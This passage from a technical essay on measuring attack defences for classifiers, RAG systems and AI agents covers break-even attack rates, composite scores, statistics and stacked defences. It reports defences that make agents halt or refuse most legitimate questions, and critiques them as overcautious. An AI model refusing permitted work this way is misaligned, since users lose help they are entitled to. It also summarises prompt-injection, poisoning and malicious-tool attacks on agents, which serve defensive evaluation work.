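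Training a twin requires knowing which examples the attacker poisoned. The owner of a suspicious model doesn't know this, though a benchmark's developers do, so Xu and colleagues tried replacing the twin with a separately trained clean model of the same design. For fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and SAU, the average error was between 0.12 and 0.68 points, which is small enough to detect the false gains on WaNet but too large to measure a tare as small as fine-tuning's on BadNets. For Neural Cleanse, I-BAU, ANP and ABL, the error was between 1.58 and 6.79 points, because their results vary so much from run to run. An evaluator would have to average over several models to get a useful figure for these four defences.

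## How should the scores be combined and compared?

A defence that lowers accuracy by 7 points on ordinary images and raises it by 47 under attack is worth having if attacks are common, but not if they are very rare. To decide whether to use it, an owner needs both figures and an estimate of how often attacks occur.

### The break-even attack rate

Let p be the share of inputs that are attacks. Write c for the clean cost (C − Dc), b for the defence benefit (Da − A) and r for the fall in the attack success rate, counted over all attacks. L is the harm of one successful attack in units of utility, so L = 10 means that one successful attack does as much harm as ten completed tasks do good. Adding the defence changes the average value of an input by

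−(1 − p)c + p(b + Lr)

The first part is the loss on ordinary inputs and the second is the gain on attacks. The sum is above zero when

p > c / (c + b + Lr)

This threshold applies when c and b + Lr are both above zero. A defence that helps under attack without reducing clean performance is worth having at any attack rate, and one that reduces clean performance and doesn't help under attack is never worth having.

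RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, provides real figures for the formula. Its main test uses CIFAR-10 and lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. In April 2026, the leaderboard listed an ordinary undefended model at 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack. The leading defended model scored 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under attack. The table sets L to zero, so it counts only lost accuracy.

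| Defence | Clean cost | Defence benefit | Break-even attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented classifier, Dc = 88% | 7 points | 47 points | 13% |
| Invented classifier, Dc = 55% | 40 points | 47 points | 46% |
| Invented classifier, Dc = 88%, adaptive attack | 7 points | 3 points | 70% |
| RobustBench, adversarial training from 2018 | 7.64 points | 44.04 points | 15% |
| RobustBench, best model with the undefended model's network | 2.62 points | 67.73 points | 3.7% |
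| RobustBench, leading model | 1.10 points | 73.71 points | 1.5% |

The 1.5% break-even rate is probably too low. The leading model has a much larger network than the undefended one and trained on 300 million extra synthetic images. An undefended model with the same network and data would probably score above 94.78%. If it scored 97%, the break-even rate would be 4.3%. The model in the row above has the same network design as the undefended one, but it also trained on extra images.

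For agents, the value of L often determines whether a defence is worth using. In the *Kairos* tests with GPT-4.1, CaMeL lowered clean utility by 44.7 points, utility under attack by 19.1 and attack success by 46.8. If L = 0, CaMeL is never worth using. The break-even rate is 62% if a successful attack cancels out one completed task, 9% if it cancels out ten, and about 1% if it cancels out a hundred. Two teams with different values of L could therefore reasonably make opposite choices from the same results.

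L should leave out any harm that the task scores already count, as they partly do under AgentDojo's stricter definition of utility.

### Why the attack rate is hard to know

An owner can't simply count attacks, because the successful ones may go unnoticed. Counting a detector's alarms can overstate the number of attacks, because some alarms are false. Suppose one input in a thousand is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless inputs. It will flag about 1.1% of all inputs, about eleven times the true attack rate.

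The attack rate also depends on the defence. Attackers may give up and look for an easier target, or they may try more often because fewer attempts succeed. Let p₀ be the attack rate without the defence and p₁ the rate with it. With L = 0, the defence is worth having when

p₀(C − A) > c + p₁(Dc − Da)

In the invented example, with Da at 52%, this becomes 90p₀ > 7 + 36p₁. If the defence deterred every attacker, it would be worth having if p₀ exceeded 7.8%. If attackers tried twice as often with the defence as without it, p₀ would have to exceed 39%, and if they tried three times as often, the defence would never be worth having. The formula scores each attempt separately, so it suits an attacker who spoils individual inputs better than one who needs a single success and then stops.

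How attackers react probably depends on what an attack costs them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) ranks four leading language models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. This cost doesn't give p, but it helps an owner judge who could afford to attack.

An owner who can't estimate p can still judge whether it is above the threshold. A public service that strangers probe all day could plausibly have a p above 1.5%, but few services would have one above 46%.

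### What single-number scores leave out

Several benchmarks avoid the question of p and L by combining task performance and attack success in a fixed formula. Zhang and colleagues proposed one in Agent Security Bench, which they call net resilient performance:

NRP = performance with no attack or defence × (1 − attack success rate)

NRP was designed to help developers choose a language model for an agent, and it works fairly well for that. Mixtral-8x7B had the lowest average attack success rate of the 13 models tested, 19.01%, but it completed none of the ordinary tasks, so its NRP is zero. The formula therefore doesn't reward an agent that is safe only because it is weak. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest NRP, 43.56%, because it completed every ordinary task, even though 56.44% of attacks on it succeeded.

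Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, use the same name for a different formula. Their benchmark attacks agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. In the formula, they replace clean performance with performance under attack because some of their attacks, such as a malicious tool that advertises itself as the best in the world, create a choice the agent never faces in a clean run. A clean score may therefore be a poor guide to performance under attack.

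Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAntibody*, use the harmonic mean of the security rate, S = 1 − attack success rate, and the task score under attack, T:

2ST / (S + T)

The harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so a system can't make up for doing no work by being perfectly secure.

A hypothetical example shows how a bad defence can score well on each formula. Without a defence, an agent completes 80% of tasks on ordinary inputs and 50% under attack, and half of the attacks succeed. One defence halts the agent at the start of every task. Another lets it read but not send, pay or delete, which stops every attack but means it can do only half of its ordinary work.

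| | Clean score | Score under attack | Attack success | NRP, Agent Security Bench | NRP, MCP Security Bench | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 25% | 50% |
| Always halts | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Read-only | 40% | 40% | 0% | 80% | 40% | 57% |

Agent Security Bench's formula uses C but not A, Dc or Da, so halting the agent doubles its score. For a defended agent, the other two formulas use Da but not C, A or Dc. They correctly give the halted agent zero, but they rate the read-only agent above the undefended one, although it does less work with and without an attack. With L = 10, the read-only restriction would be worth having only if more than 7.5% of inputs were attacks.

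Using Dc instead of C would improve Agent Security Bench's formula, but it would still leave out Da. AgentAntibody stores attack patterns and, when it recognises one, blocks only the affected text or action. Weng and colleagues also tested a version that abandons the whole task instead. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, that version completed 65.0% of tasks without an attack and 13.8% with one, while the full system completed 63.3% and 57.5%. The revised formula gives the version that abandons tasks a slightly higher score than the full system, 63.2% against 60.9%, whereas the harmonic mean gives it a much lower one, 24.2% against 72.0%.

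The harmonic mean can also rise while the clean score falls, as it did in the same tests. When AgentAntibody started with a few attack patterns written by volunteers, its harmonic mean rose from 72.0% to 74.1%, but its clean score fell from 63.3% to 60.0%. The undefended agent's clean score was 70.0%, so the gap between the two agents' clean scores grew from 6.7 to 10.0 points.

The MCP Security Bench formula also gave a higher score to a real defence whose benefit is doubtful. Averaged over ten models, MCIP, a classifier that looks for risky tool calls, reduced attack success from 40.35% to 28.69% and task completion under attack from 56.50% to 48.91%. The formula's score, NRP, rose from 33.70% to 34.88%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a successful attack does, which the formula does not take into account. DER, a rating for backdoor defences, fixes the weights in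 a similar way.

An evaluator who needs a single number can calculate the average value per input, (1 − p)Dc + pDa − pL × attack success rate, and state the values of p and L used. Readers who disagree with those values can then recalculate the average with their own.

### Differences too small to see

All of these calculations treat the scores as exact, but an evaluator estimates them from a sample. If a system completes a share s of n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

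√(s(1 − s) / n)

With 100 tasks and a score of 83%, the standard error is about 4 points, so the 95% interval extends about 7 points either side. The difference between two such scores from separate sets of tasks has a standard error of about 5 points, which is too large to distinguish a drop of 2 or 3 points in the clean score from sampling noise. Reducing the 95% margin on the difference to 2 points would take about 2,700 tasks for each system. Image datasets can easily be this large (CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images), but few agent benchmarks have close to 2,700 tasks.

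Testing both systems on the same inputs makes the comparison much more precise, because the inputs on which they agree cancel out. Suppose the undefended agent completes 83 of 100 tasks and the defended agent completes 80 of the same 100. If the defended agent fails four tasks that the undefended agent completes, and completes one that the undefended agent fails, the standard error of the 3-point drop is 2.2 points. It would be 5.5 points if each agent were tested on a separate sample of 100 tasks. Even so, if the defence made no difference, a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur more than a third of the time.

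Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) use paired comparisons throughout *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*. They test image purifiers, which are meant to remove an attacker's changes from an image before it reaches the model. Their agent looks at a web-shop page with five products and has to pick the one the user asked for, while the attacker alters the photo of one of the other products. The main purifier, DC-4, adds noise to the page and then removes the noise with an image-generating model.

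On 200 clean pages, DC-4 lowered accuracy by 3.0 points. To get a 95% interval for this drop, the researchers redrew the 200 pages at random 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and kept each page's defended and undefended results together. The interval ran from −0.3 to 6.5 points, so the true drop could plausibly be zero or twice the estimate.

That uncertainty also affects the break-even rate. Without a defence, one type of attack made the agent choose the attacker's product on 37 of 60 pages, so its accuracy under attack was at most 38.3%. With DC-4, its accuracy was 57.5% against attackers who knew about the defence, so the benefit was at least 19.2 points. With L = 0, the break-even rate is then at most 14% if the clean cost is 3.0 points and at most 25% if it is 6.5. If the true cost is zero or less, DC-4 is worth having at any attack rate. The 57.5% score is also uncertain, with an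 interval from 45.0% to 70.0%.

Lin and colleagues also compared defences at matched losses in clean performance, so that none could look more robust just by damaging the image more. Among simple treatments that reduced clean performance no more than DC-4 did, such as mild JPEG compression, the best kept 40.0% accuracy against attacks built to survive web processing, compared with 85.0% for DC-4. The interval for this 45-point gap runs from 30.8 to 55.8, so 60 pages were enough to establish a large difference but would be too few to establish a small one. These attackers didn't know which defence the agent used, and JPEG compression kept only 8.3% accuracy against attackers who did.

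### Choosing settings and repeating runs

An evaluator who tries many settings and reports the best one will usually overstate its performance, because part of its lead is luck. Lin and colleagues chose their settings on one set of inputs, then confirmed the main results on new pages with products from different classes. Under the worst of eight attacks on each new page, DC-4 kept 83.2% and the best simple treatment of matched cost kept 44.0%. The researchers also applied Holm's correction, which sets stricter thresholds for multiple statistical tests because one may otherwise succeed by chance.

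They used a larger sample for some of the confirmation. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, DC-4 lowered the clean score by 4.0 points on 250 questions, with an interval from 0.5 to 7.6. On 1,000 new questions it lowered the score by 5.9 points, with an interval from 4.0 to 7.9. With four times as many questions, the interval was a little over half as wide, close to the half expected from the square root in the formula.

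Repeated runs average out the randomness of a purifier or an agent on each task, but they don't add new tasks. With three runs of 100 tasks, a correct confidence interval groups the three results for each task instead of treating all 300 results as independent.

Repeats can also be part of a defence. A single pass of DC-4 lowered clean accuracy on TextVQA by 10.8 points on average, while a vote over 20 passes lowered it by 4.0. Each pass took 1.41 seconds, so the vote would need about 28 seconds per image if the passes ran one after another. Reporting only the smaller loss would hide the extra time needed to achieve it.

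### The worst attack on each input

Averaging over attacks hides the one that works, as DeepSec's rankings did. Taking the attack with the lowest average score is better but can still flatter a defence. If two attacks each leave accuracy at 60%, but they fool the model on different images, an attacker who can choose between them for each image may bring it down to 20%. The evaluator should count an input as correct only if the model gets it right under every attack tried:

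Da = average over inputs of the lowest result under any attack

AutoAttack, the standard test on RobustBench, combines several attacks in this way, only some of which use the model's internals. The leaderboard also records the lowest accuracy to which any known attack has reduced each model. MeanSparse, a defence that changes how signals pass through an already trained network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, above the leader's 73.71%. A stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%, which puts MeanSparse in second place.

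Counting an input as a failure if the system fails under any of the attacks can exaggerate the damage when the system behaves randomly. For example, if an agent has an independent 10% chance of failing each run of a task, testing it with eight attacks that have no effect will still lower its score from 90% to 43%, the chance of passing all eight runs. An evaluator can avoid this by finding the worst attack on each input in one set of runs and then scoring that attack in new runs. Lin and colleagues scored their adaptive attacks with fresh noise for a similar purpose.

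### Stacked defences

Owners often use several defences together, but testing each one separately is not enough to estimate their combined miss rate, which also depends on how often they miss the same attacks. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, together they miss 1% if their mistakes are independent and 10% if they miss exactly the same attacks.

A master's thesis by Yingyan He (2026), *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, measured how much defences can interfere with one another. It concerns a system that answers questions about UK building regulations by looking them up in a collection of documents. The attacker adds documents with false values, such as the wrong minimum width for an escape stair. The defence has three layers:

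- A retrieval filter removes text from documents that are not on an approved list.
- A graph check compares the system's stored facts with a table of known values.
- An answer check withholds an answer if a second model can't confirm it from the cited text.

The experiment covered all eight on/off combinations of the three layers, with three runs of each, using 72 questions that the attacker had targeted and 78 others. Four of the combinations show the main result. A refusal counts as a wrong answer in both accuracy columns.

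| Layers in use | Attack success | Targeted questions refused | Targeted questions correct | Other questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0.0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Retrieval filter | 2.3% | 0.0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Filter and answer check | 0.0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

Adding the answer check to the filter turned a system that answered most questions correctly into one that refused most of them, although the last row is the best on attack success alone. Every refusal happened because the checking model couldn't confirm an answer, never because it detected a contradiction with the evidence.

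Without defences, the system got 42.1% of targeted questions right. The filter alone raised this by 43.5 points and the answer check alone lowered it by 37.5, so adding the two effects predicts about 48% for the pair. The actual figure was 19.4%, because the check withheld many answers that the filter had made correct. The filter's effect fell from 43.5 points alone to 14.8 alongside the answer check and 9.7 alongside both other layers, so no single figure describes its contribution.

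The graph check changed accuracy by less than 3 points in any combination. The undefended system's accuracy ranged from 38.9% to 47.2% across three runs, so the experiment can't show whether the graph check has any effect. The experiment also covers only one system and one set of documents, and the interaction may be much weaker with an answer check that refuses less.

The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of layers, and six layers have 64. A shorter plan is to test the undefended system, the full stack, and the full stack with each layer removed in turn, which takes eight tests for six layers. In the thesis, this plan would have been enough to find the problem, because removing the answer check from the full stack raised accuracy on targeted questions from 16.7% to 84.3%.

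### A filled-in report

This table gives the full results for the invented classifier, assuming the same 1,000 test images in every setting. The attack details and timings are also invented. Each ± gives a 95% interval, and the intervals for differences are paired. The results under adaptive attack make this defence hard to justify. With the loss of clean accuracy and the benefit both at the ends of their intervals, the break-even rate could be as low as about 50% or as high as about 90%.

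| Item | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean baseline (C) | 95.0% ± 1.4 | 95.0% ± 1.4 |
| Attacked baseline (A) | 5.0% ± 1.4 | 5.0% ± 1.4 |
| Defended clean score (Dc) | 88.0% ± 2.0 | 88.0% ± 2.0 |
| Defended attacked score (Da) | 52.0% ± 3.1 | 8.0% ± 1.7 |
| Clean cost (C − Dc) | 7.0 points ± 1.8 | 7.0 points ± 1.8 |
| Defence benefit (Da − A) | 47.0 points ± 3.2 | 3.0 points ± 1.9 |
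| Attack success, undefended | 900 of the 950 images correct before the attack (94.7%) | 900 of 950 (94.7%) |
| Attack success, defended | 360 of the 880 images correct before the attack (40.9%) | 800 of 880 (90.9%) |
| Attacker's limit | each pixel changes by at most 8/255 | same |
| Attacker's knowledge | full access to the undefended model only | full access to the model under test, including any defence |
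| Attacker's effort | 100 gradient steps, 5 restarts | 1,000 gradient steps, 10 restarts, then 5,000 queries without gradients; worst result per image |
| Overhead | 13 ms per image, up from 10 ms | same |
| Break-even attack rate (L = 0) | 13% | 70% |
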